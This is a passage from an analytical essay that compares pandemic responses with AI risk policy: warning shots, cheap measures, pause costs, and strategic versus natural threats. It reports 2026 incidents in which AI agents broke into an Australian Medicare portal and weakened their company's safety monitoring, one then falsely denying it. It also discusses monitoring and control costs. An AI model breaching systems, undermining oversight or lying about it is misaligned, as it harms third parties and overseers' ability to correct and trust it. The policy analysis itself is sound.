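This was still too slow to contain a virus that spread so easily. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Effective COVID-19 Control*, scored the early responses of several Asian governments. A measure counted in full if a government introduced it before any confirmed cases, and not at all once there had been 100. Hong Kong scored 62.4, Taiwan 55.9 and mainland China 4.2. The comparison is unfair to China, because its doctors first had to realise that the virus was new, while its neighbours were preparing for a virus that had already been found. Experience helped most in places that had both suffered from SARS and been warned from elsewhere.

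Some countries did well with very little experience of SARS. Australia and New Zealand had each recorded about four COVID-19 deaths per million people by July 2020, compared with 397 in the United States and 596 in Britain. Being islands helped them, but they also had pandemic plans, and New Zealand had been rehearsing its plan since 2001. Tang and colleagues also describe many poorer countries where the fear that hospitals would not cope led to early action, much as the memory of SARS did elsewhere.

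### Why experience fades

Canada had one of the worst SARS outbreaks outside Asia, with 44 deaths in Toronto, yet it was slow to respond to COVID-19. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) explains how it lost what it had learned. After SARS, Canada created a national public health agency and stockpiled protective equipment. It also had a unit that scanned the world for signs of new outbreaks. But the government later took control of the agency's budget and staff away from its chief doctor. By 2010, officials were unsure what was in the stockpile. Spending on warehouses fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019. That year, two million expired masks were thrown away because a warehouse was closing. In late 2018, with no pandemic in sight, the outbreak-scanning unit was told to concentrate on domestic matters.

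This fits a theory called atrophy of vigilance, according to which people start to relax precautions within a year or two of a disaster, and those precautions have weakened badly within a decade. COVID-19 reached South Korea less than five years after MERS, but it reached Canada 17 years after SARS.

Taiwan is a problem for this explanation, because 17 years had passed there too. But in that time its command centre had handled influenza outbreaks in 2009 and 2013 and dengue fever in 2015. Regular use may have kept the centre working and made it harder to cut. Witek and Schwartz note that the nuclear power and civil aviation industries have also stayed vigilant for decades, partly because regulators require it.

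Individuals forget dangers too. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of Americans with flood insurance jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. Communities that escaped the flood but watched the same local television also bought more insurance, but the increase was only a third as large. This suggests that seeing a disaster on the news has some effect, but much less than living through it.

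A near miss can even make people less careful. In *Pandemic ethics*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg described research on people who had been through a hurricane with little harm. They tended to think future hurricanes less likely and less damaging, so they were less likely to evacuate. Some had only been at the edge of the storm but believed they had felt its full force, which Sandberg called "false experience".

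Politicians also have an electoral reason to neglect preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that each dollar the United States spent on preparing for natural disasters prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. They found that voters nevertheless rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand. Preparing for an AI catastrophe is likely to win politicians even less credit, because voters have never seen one.

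### What could count as experience of AI

Rehearsal is the only way to gain experience without harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and governments could rehearse for AI emergencies in the same way. But a rehearsal is useful only if someone acts on the results. From January to August 2019, American officials ran a pandemic simulation called Crimson Contagion. Federal agencies argued over who was in charge, hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available, and cities made their own decisions about closing schools. Much the same happened when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

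Real incidents may be harder to ignore. In 2026, besides the attack on Hugging Face, there were many smaller cases of AI agents misbehaving. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

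In two cases that OpenAI described in October, agents also took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

Governments' reactions varied. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in September about the extinction warning from the researcher who had left Anthropic, and said that such warnings from inside the companies had to be taken seriously. He was nevertheless more worried about cyberattacks than about extinction, and thought it took quite severe leaps of logic to get from misbehaving models to an existential threat (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). President Trump had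 called talk of AI risks a hoax, and the White House had reportedly told other members of the G20, a group of large economies, to avoid new global rules.

By the end of November, Trump had discussed AI with President Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", though he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The United States had already announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents in September.

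On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would seek agreement on it while leading the G20 in 2027. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before any British law on AI.

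### Whether the incidents of 2026 were warning shots

These incidents did little harm, but they served as warning shots by showing that AI agents could break into other organisations' systems and undermine the monitoring meant to catch them. They may have had some effect. Within about two months, Trump went from calling the risks a hoax to discussing guardrails with China. But it is hard to know how much the incidents contributed. Narayan was responding to the researcher's warning, which had been seen 175 million times, rather than to anything an AI system had done.

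So far, the AI incidents have led mostly to talks, principles and proposals, including several bills in the US Congress. South Korea responded to MERS much more concretely, with new powers, new staff and a working rule on emergency tests. But regulators first used that rule 15 months after the outbreak began. Most of the AI incidents became public only in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to say that governments have ignored them.

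Governments may not have that much time with AI, though. Taiwan could reuse its old checkpoints after 17 years because the virus that causes COVID-19 was still similar enough to its 2003 relative. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about 18-fold in 15 months, so the rules governments write for the AI agents of 2026 may be out of date within two years, even if nobody has forgotten the reasons for them.

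The incidents may also have been too mild. Ru and colleagues found the strongest reactions in countries where people had died of SARS, and a breach with minor direct effects is unlikely to leave as deep an impression. Like a hurricane that misses, it could even make governments less worried, because they might conclude that they have now seen AI systems get out of control and that the damage was manageable. Soares doubted that even a serious warning would change much.

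### Whether small failures prepare people for large ones

Krakovna hoped that limited AI disasters would give institutions some practice. Whether they do depends partly on whether small and large failures have the same causes. This is often true in civil aviation, where a fault that causes a near miss on one flight can cause a crash on another. Investigators can find the fault and airlines can fix it. Shah's hope of learning from weaker AI systems also depends on small and large misalignment failures having the same causes.

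That kind of learning requires finding the cause. After MERS, investigators could trace most infections to five patients, so South Korea knew what to fix. OpenAI could not fully explain why its agents had weakened its monitoring. It can still build stronger safeguards, and it paused some training to do so, but it cannot be confident that a more capable system will fail in the same way.

Small failures are most misleading about whether people could recover from a catastrophe. After each incident in 2026, people could still stop the agents, investigate and repair the damage, which would be impossible after a lasting loss of control. A government that had become good at cleaning up after AI incidents would have practised the wrong skill, much as Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Governments would benefit more from practising the steps that come before control is lost, such as noticing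 that an agent is misbehaving, warning the people at risk and shutting the agent down.

The Medicare breach exposed a weakness in one of those steps, the reporting of incidents. After SARS, China set time limits for reporting outbreaks, and by late January 2020 its doctors had to report a suspected case of COVID-19 within two hours of diagnosis. Australia's government did not learn for about three months that an AI agent had broken into a public health portal. Governments can require companies to report AI incidents within hours without understanding why agents misbehave or agreeing on how likely extinction is. The Manchester Compact could include such a deadline, but Britain does not take over the G20 presidency until 2027, and the G20's members would have to agree.

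## Are there cheap measures that work?

A deadline for reporting AI incidents would cost companies little, but governments would learn of an incident only after it had happened. Wei Dai's claim was about cheap measures that prevent the harm. His examples for COVID-19 were high-quality masks for everyone and closed borders, and neither fits perfectly. Masks were cheap, but researchers still disagree about how much they helped. Closed borders worked extremely well for a few countries, but at considerable cost.

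### Masks

The largest trial of masks took place in Bangladesh between November 2020 and April 2021. Jason Abaluck and colleagues, who reported it in *Science* in 2022, randomly split 600 villages, with over 340,000 adults, into two groups. In one group, field workers gave out free masks for eight weeks and local leaders encouraged people to wear them. Proper mask-wearing reached 42 per cent there, compared with 13 per cent in the other villages. In the mask villages, 0.68 per cent of adults had symptoms and a positive blood test, compared with 0.76 per cent in the other villages, a reduction of about 9 per cent. Surgical masks seemed to work better than cloth ones, especially for people over 60. An early version of the paper estimated that a larger programme would cost between 10,000 and 52,000 dollars per life saved.

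Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and found only 20 fewer confirmed cases in the mask villages than in the others (1,086 against 1,106). The difference in rates was larger because the original researchers had enrolled about 9 per cent more people in the mask villages. Field workers knew which villages were getting masks, so they may have recruited people differently there. If so, some of the apparent benefit could come from who joined the trial.

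A review of trials published in January 2023 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, added to the dispute. It found that people encouraged to wear surgical masks had 1 per cent more laboratory-confirmed infections with influenza or COVID-19 than people who were not. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference. But the margin of error ran from a 28 per cent reduction to a 42 per cent increase, so masks could have helped a good deal. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said it was wrong to conclude that masks don't work, because the review had examined whether promoting masks slows infections and the results were inconclusive.

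Most people in the Bangladeshi villages given masks went without one, and the rest wore cloth or surgical masks. Wei Dai had in mind better masks, worn by everyone. That might have worked much better, but nobody has tested it on whole communities.

### Vaccines

Vaccines are a stronger example of a cheap measure, although they came late. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December 2020, almost 11 months after the genetic sequence of the virus was published.

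Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ widely. In *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million after allowing for deaths that countries had failed to record as COVID-19. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4 million) for 2020 to 2024. Watson's team simulated how the virus would have spread without vaccines, so their total includes people who avoided infection because others were vaccinated. Ioannidis's team used a simpler calculation and assumed that infection was less deadly.

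Vaccines look cheap on either estimate. Ioannidis and colleagues calculated that it took about 5,400 doses to prevent one death. At 20 dollars a dose, roughly what the United States first paid Pfizer, that is 108,000 dollars per life. Countries gave more than 8 billion doses in the first year, so Watson's higher figure implies about 400 doses per life, or 8,000 dollars. Delivery cost extra, but American government agencies routinely value a life at about 10 million dollars when deciding whether a safety measure is worthwhile.

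### Borders and early restrictions

Until there was a vaccine, how hard it was to control the virus depended heavily on how early a government acted. Suppose a country has 100 cases and each infected person has met 20 others. Health workers have to trace and quarantine 2,000 people. After cases double five times, they have to find 64,000, and a government that cannot do this may have to ask everyone to stay at home.

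New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan all closed their borders to most foreigners on 19 or 20 March 2020. New Zealand announced a strict lockdown four days later, when it had 102 cases and no deaths. By 8 June it had no known active cases and had lifted almost all domestic restrictions. Taiwan, which screened travellers early, avoided a national lockdown in 2020, and its economy grew by about 3 per cent that year.

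Closing a border is much less useful once the virus is inside the country. Italy stopped flights from China on 31 January 2020, but the virus was probably already in Italy, and travellers from China could still arrive through other countries.

Closing borders was also expensive, and it kept citizens from travelling freely. Before the pandemic, foreign visitors had provided about a fifth of New Zealand's export income. The country did not fully reopen until July 2022, and many citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for a place in quarantine before they could go home. In April 2022, New Zealand's High Court ruled that this system had unjustifiably restricted some citizens' right to return. For over a year and a half, Australia also stopped most of its citizens from leaving. However, New Zealand's economy shrank by about 11 per cent in the quarter of the lockdown but recovered the loss in the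 next quarter. Both countries also had far fewer deaths than Britain or the United States.

In its second report, published in November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the country's response as too little, too late. It concluded that starting the lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. It also thought that a lockdown might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if the government had introduced milder restrictions sooner.

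The figure of 23,000 depends on a model. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that starting the lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, but the lower figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 15,900 to 38,400. Such a model has to separate the effect of the lockdown from the effect of people already staying at home before it began.

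Critics of lockdowns argue that they did more harm than good. The Inquiry acknowledged lasting damage to the economy, to children and to patients whose other illnesses went untreated. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils lost about a third of a year's learning. But when Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules, they found that customer visits fell by 60 per cent mostly because people chose to stay away. Legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. This weakens the case against lockdowns, because much of the economic loss would have happened anyway, but it also suggests that the orders may have prevented fewer infections than their supporters believed.

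### Why the ozone treaty was easier than the climate treaty

Comparing ozone depletion and climate change helps test whether cheap measures make societies more willing to act, because both problems involved invisible gases, worldwide harm and a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 almost eliminated the use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did little to slow greenhouse gas emissions.

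Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributed much of the difference to each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. The benefits would have been $1,373 billion even if no other country had taken part. For Kyoto, Sunstein used an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. The expected return to the United States on each dollar spent was therefore about $170 for the ozone treaty and four cents for the climate treaty.

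The ozone treaty was cheap because companies could replace the chemicals it restricted. American shoppers had already turned against aerosol sprays that contained them, which made the old products less profitable and encouraged companies to develop substitutes. Fossil fuels had no such easy substitute in 1997. Greenhouse gases also accumulate, and Sunstein noted that even eliminating all emissions from the United States and China would not have greatly reduced the problem.

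Orszag and Dinan (2011) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-destroying chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. This suggests that a country's general willingness to act on environmental dangers does not alone explain which countries led on the Montreal and Kyoto treaties.

The comparison covers only two treaties, and Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, thought it played down important differences between the problems. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis could measure them. The estimates also leave out later falls in the cost of a measure. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new solar farms cost about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010. A danger with no cheap remedy now might have one later if somebody pays to develop it.

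### When one success is enough and when everyone must comply

A cheap measure can still fail if too few people adopt it. Economists distinguish between best-shot problems, which one success solves for everyone, and weakest-link problems, which require every participant to do their part. Developing a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem, because once one team invents a vaccine, other countries can use it. Preventing a loss of control over advanced AI could be a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer might be enough to cause it.

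Suppose ten vaccine projects each have a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent. Now suppose ten AI developers each have a 95 per cent chance of following a safety rule. The chance that all ten follow it is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. Each developer would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable to raise the chance of full compliance to 95 per cent.

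Both calculations assume that one project's success or one developer's compliance doesn't affect the chances of the others. But vaccine projects can share a flaw. Most of the early COVID-19 vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus, and if that had been a mistake, many would have failed together. If all ten projects must succeed or fail together, the chance of getting a vaccine falls from 89 to 20 per cent. If the AI developers must all comply or all fail to comply, the chance of full compliance rises from 60 to 95 per cent. So it makes sense to fund vaccine projects that differ from each other, but to put AI developers under the same rules and the same inspectors.

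Full compliance is also more likely when there are fewer developers. If only three companies could build a dangerous system, the chance that all three comply would be 86 per cent, even if they acted independently.

Protection from pandemics and from AI depends partly on what one country or laboratory does and partly on what the others do, so neither is purely a best-shot or a weakest-link problem. New Zealand could protect itself from COVID-19 by closing its border, whatever other countries did, but nobody could eradicate the virus while it was spreading elsewhere. With AI, one laboratory might discover how to align very powerful systems and share the method, but every developer would still have to use it. They would be much more likely to do so if it added little to their costs. Companies were likewise more willing to replace ozone-destroying chemicals when the substitutes added little to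 theirs.

### What it costs to test and monitor AI

Some ways to make AI safer cost a modest amount compared with building it. One is to monitor AI agents as they work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. Simple detectors check every piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

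That is a significant expense, but a company could bear it without giving up its product. The larger problem is that monitoring and testing do not catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks and released to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that tests before this release had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write better tests. Testing should improve this way, but the approach works only if the missed failures are small enough to survive. In October, OpenAI described incidents in which agents weakened its monitoring, which suggests that monitoring may also become less reliable as agents become more capable.

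### What short pauses have achieved

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

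The price of idle equipment gives a rough estimate of what a two-week delay costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about 41 billion dollars, about two-thirds of it for computers and related equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, leaving all of it idle for two weeks wastes about 210 million dollars. OpenAI may have lost much less than that, because it could still use its computers for other work. Losing two weeks to competitors may have mattered more than the idle equipment.

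In a second pause soon afterwards, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September it also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

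According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Two short pauses helped put these useful safeguards in place. But the August pause did not prevent the September incident, and nobody outside the company knows how much either pause reduced the chance of a serious accident.

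### How much time a compulsory wait would buy

At the end of November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would make such delays routine. Once a company had trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build better ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would slow recursive self-improvement. The company could presumably still sell the new model during the wait and continue its research with older models, so the delay should cost it much less than shutting down its computers.

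For the same reason, it may not delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the delays with models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The first two columns of estimates below are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

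| Length of wait | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The estimates are not independent, and Lifland stressed that his were very uncertain. He also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock explained that the effect is small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, or slightly more than one doubling of AI time horizons at METR's rate.

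Anthropic voluntarily adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thought his estimate was slightly low. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delays to cost much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how inadequate he found the offer. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly is no substitute for stopping.

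### What a general pause would cost

In a general pause, every developer would stop training more powerful systems. Nobody has tried this, but economists have estimated how much the AI boom adds to the American economy, which gives some idea of what a pause might cost.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported. The gain is about 0.6 per cent, or roughly 200 billion dollars a year, if the accompanying rise in share prices is included. In the model, if the building stopped and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would be unpleasant but far milder than a recession, whereas the pandemic reduced US output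 by nearly 4 per cent.

These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of a pause. The loss could be smaller, because companies could keep using their existing models and might still need some new data centres to run them. It could also be larger, because Furman left out any productivity gains from using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) suggests that those gains are still small, but they might grow. A long pause would also delay the medical advances that Amodei hopes for.

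A pause would probably become more expensive with time. Furman estimated that if spending on data centres keeps growing by half a per cent of output a year, it will add about 0.7 per cent to output by the end of 2028, even without counting share prices. Van Nieuwerburgh expected construction to require 10.3 trillion dollars between 2025 and 2032 and noted that companies were increasingly borrowing to pay for it. The more they borrow, the more a sudden stop could hurt their lenders. As with the virus, acting early could be cheaper, although the cost of stopping AI would not necessarily double every few days.

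A pause would stop training only if every developer obeyed it, so it also has the weakest-link problem. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland wanted to pause immediately and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China was determined to race, he wanted the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. On that view, a pause of only a few months would be of limited use even if everyone obeyed it.

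### How much it would be worth paying

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used the pandemic as a guide to what AI safety might be worth. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about 85,000 dollars.

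A high value on survival does not justify spending money on measures that fail. Jones's simplest formula therefore has three parts:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones used a cautious value of 0.01. The risk is 1 per cent, and an average American's remaining life is valued at about 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 per cent, so the country should spend a little under 2 per cent of its income.

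In his fuller model, the danger arrives after ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. If the starting risk is 1 per cent, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If it is 0.5 per cent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 per cent. These figures leave out the value of future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds, by a different method, that even on a very low estimate of the risk, it would be worth giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it.

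Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In those runs, the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, with his other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective or if the starting risk is 0.1 per cent.

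The comparison with COVID-19 has weaknesses, some of which Jones mentioned. The pandemic was fairly short, while spending on AI would go on for years, and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount even for the virus. Nobody chose that amount as a budget, either. Much of it was lost because frightened people stayed at home, so it does not show that voters would agree to pay as much in advance for AI safety.

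Jones's value of life also gives a rough break-even point for a pause. If a pause cost 0.6 per cent of output, each American would lose about 510 dollars a year. At 10 million dollars per life, that would be worth paying to lower each person's chance of dying that year by about one in 20,000, or 17,000 lives across the country. A pause could easily do that much good if it reduced a real risk of extinction. But if it delayed medical advances that would have saved more than 17,000 lives, it would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile.

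The most uncertain number is how much any measure would reduce the danger. Researchers could test masks by comparing hundreds of villages, and they still argued about an effect of 9 per cent. Jones had no such trial for AI, so he assumed that spending a year's output might remove anything from none to 99 per cent of the removable risk.

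## Does a threat with aims of its own provoke a response or defeat it?

The trial in Bangladesh tested masks against a virus, which cannot adapt on purpose. If masks blocked some of the virus in one village, they would probably block about as much in the next. A strategic threat, which does adapt on purpose, may find a way around a measure that worked in testing. Wei Dai thought this made AI harder to respond to than COVID-19. But people react strongly to enemies, so a threat with aims may also get their attention sooner.

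### Chance and attackers

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. The best division depends on whether the danger comes from chance or from an attacker.

Suppose a disaster or an attack would cause a loss of 100 at one site and 60 at another, and a government can afford to protect only one. If a natural disaster hits the first site with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, the expected losses are 20 and 48. The government should protect the second site and expect to lose 20. But an attacker who sees this will attack the first site and cause a loss of 100. Against an attacker, the government should protect the first site and lose 60 at the second.

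The government may be able to do better by dividing its budget. Suppose that spending any share of the budget at a site prevents the same share of the loss there.

| Where the government spends its budget | Expected loss to nature | Loss to an attacker who sees the defences |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first site | 48 | 60 |
| All on the second site | 20 | 100 |
| Five-eighths on the first, three-eighths on the second | 37.5 | 37.5 |

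When the government splits the budget this way, the attacker can destroy 37.5 at either site and gains nothing by choosing between them. Against a natural hazard, the split wastes money, because each 1 per cent of the budget saves an expected 0.48 at the second site but only 0.2 at the first. Golany and colleagues found that this pattern holds generally. A defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat strikes by chance, but spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an attacker.

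Even the best defence in the table loses 37.5 to the attacker, compared with 20 to nature. An attacker who knows the defences can always do at least as much damage as a random strike, so a danger with aims is harder to defend against than one without, even when everything else is the same.

A government may not know which kind of danger it faces. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* addresses this problem. If the government in the example could protect only one site, it should choose the first if it thought the chance that it faced an attacker was above about 41 per cent. Governments have to make a similar judgement about AI, because nobody knows how strategic future systems will be.

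### How an attacker responds to better defences

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, allowed the attacker to decide how hard to try. In one of their examples, the probability that an attack succeeds is

P = a / (10 × (a + d + 1))

where a is the attacker's effort, d is what the defender spends, and the 1 represents the security the target already had. The attacker chooses the effort that gives the best return, which is the value of success multiplied by P, minus the effort.

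If success is worth 500 to the attacker and the defender spends nothing, the attacker does best with an effort of about 6.1, which gives the attack an 8.6 per cent chance of success. If the defender spent 11.5 and the attacker's effort stayed the same, the chance would fall to 3.3 per cent. But the attacker's best reply is to double the effort to about 12.5, so the chance falls only to 5 per cent. As the defender spends still more, the attacker tries less hard, and gives up once the defender spends 49.

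One advantage of facing a threat with aims is that preparation can deter it, which is impossible with a virus. But an attacker gives up only if it has much to lose by trying, and an AI system might have little to lose.

Attackers can also switch targets. Zhuang and Bier concluded that protecting many separate targets from terrorists is often poor value, because the terrorists can attack whichever is least protected. They made an exception for measures that protect every target at once, such as intelligence and border security. For AI, the closest equivalent to border security is probably monitoring and containing systems at the companies that build them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to make society more resilient, partly through better cyber defences. Those defences would help against accidents but would be less useful against a capable AI system that could look for a hospital or power company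 that had not installed them.

An attacker may also know things that the defender does not. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes two possible attacks, with a 30 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of success. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the toll of one attack to 100,000, or the toll of each to 200,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether the likelier attack would work, and will switch to the other if not, partial protection against both saves an expected 576,000 lives. Guarding only against the likelier attack, which seems sensible, saves 540,000.

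An attacker can change plans in response to the defender's predictions. Brown and Cox described an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and picks one from the middle, where the defender is less prepared but success is still plausible. Publishing the ranking would then make it wrong. AI developers publish much of their safety research, and AI systems learn from published text, so a system could learn a good deal about how people plan to control it.

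Zhuang and Bier found, however, that a defender should generally advertise its defences, since an attacker who knows about them may try less hard. But secrecy can help when the defender cannot protect everything. The government with two sites and enough money to protect one could choose between them secretly and at random, protecting the first site five times in eight, which would reduce its average loss to an attacker from 60 to 37.5. By the same logic, companies and governments could announce that they inspect AI systems but keep the timing and content of the inspections secret.

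### Adapting without foresight

The COVID-19 virus also got around people's defences. *SARS-CoV-2* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2024) attributes new variants mainly to people's immunity, measures against the disease, and selection for better infection of the upper airway. *Transition from infectivity and immune escape to pure escape* (Kotzen, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) used 5,732 experiments to estimate the effects of 835 mutations. Greater infectivity was important for the early variants, but later ones spread mainly because they were better at escaping immunity, an ability they gained gradually as many mutations each added a little.

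None of this required a plan. *Impact of mAb-induced A475V substitution on viral fitness and antibody neutralization* explains that the mutations are random and that most make no difference or harm the virus. The few that help become common because the viruses carrying them leave more copies.

Natural selection spreads a mutation only if it helps the virus now. A variant cannot hold back this year to infect more people next year, or prepare for a vaccine that nobody has received. Defenders can therefore watch which variants are spreading and update the vaccine, although they will be some months behind. A strategic threat could prepare for a defence before anyone used it, or do nothing alarming until it had a good chance of success.

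Some AI systems have already acted against their overseers' wishes, though people have so far been able to stop them. Present systems therefore seem to fall between a virus and a human enemy, and more capable ones may be closer to a human enemy.

A flawed AI system can also pass a test without having any aims. Developers keep the versions that pass their tests and correct the others, so a flaw that the tests miss can survive, much as a variant survives if antibodies fail to recognise it. A government that doubts whether AI systems can scheme therefore still has reason to worry about unreliable tests.

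Misuse of AI is strategic whatever the systems are like, because the people misusing them have aims. A pandemic can be strategic too. COVID-19 had no aims, but someone who released an engineered virus could choose a time and place to do the most harm.

### Why enemies alarm people

In a newspaper column that appears in full in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert asked why Americans worried so much more about terrorism than about global warming. He argued that humans evolved to react to threats with four features:

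- Somebody intends the harm. People are fascinated by what others want and plan, so they notice a small hostile act more readily than a large accident.
- The threat offends their sense of right and wrong.
- The harm is imminent.
- The change is sudden. People put up with gradual changes, such as worsening traffic, that they would never accept overnight.

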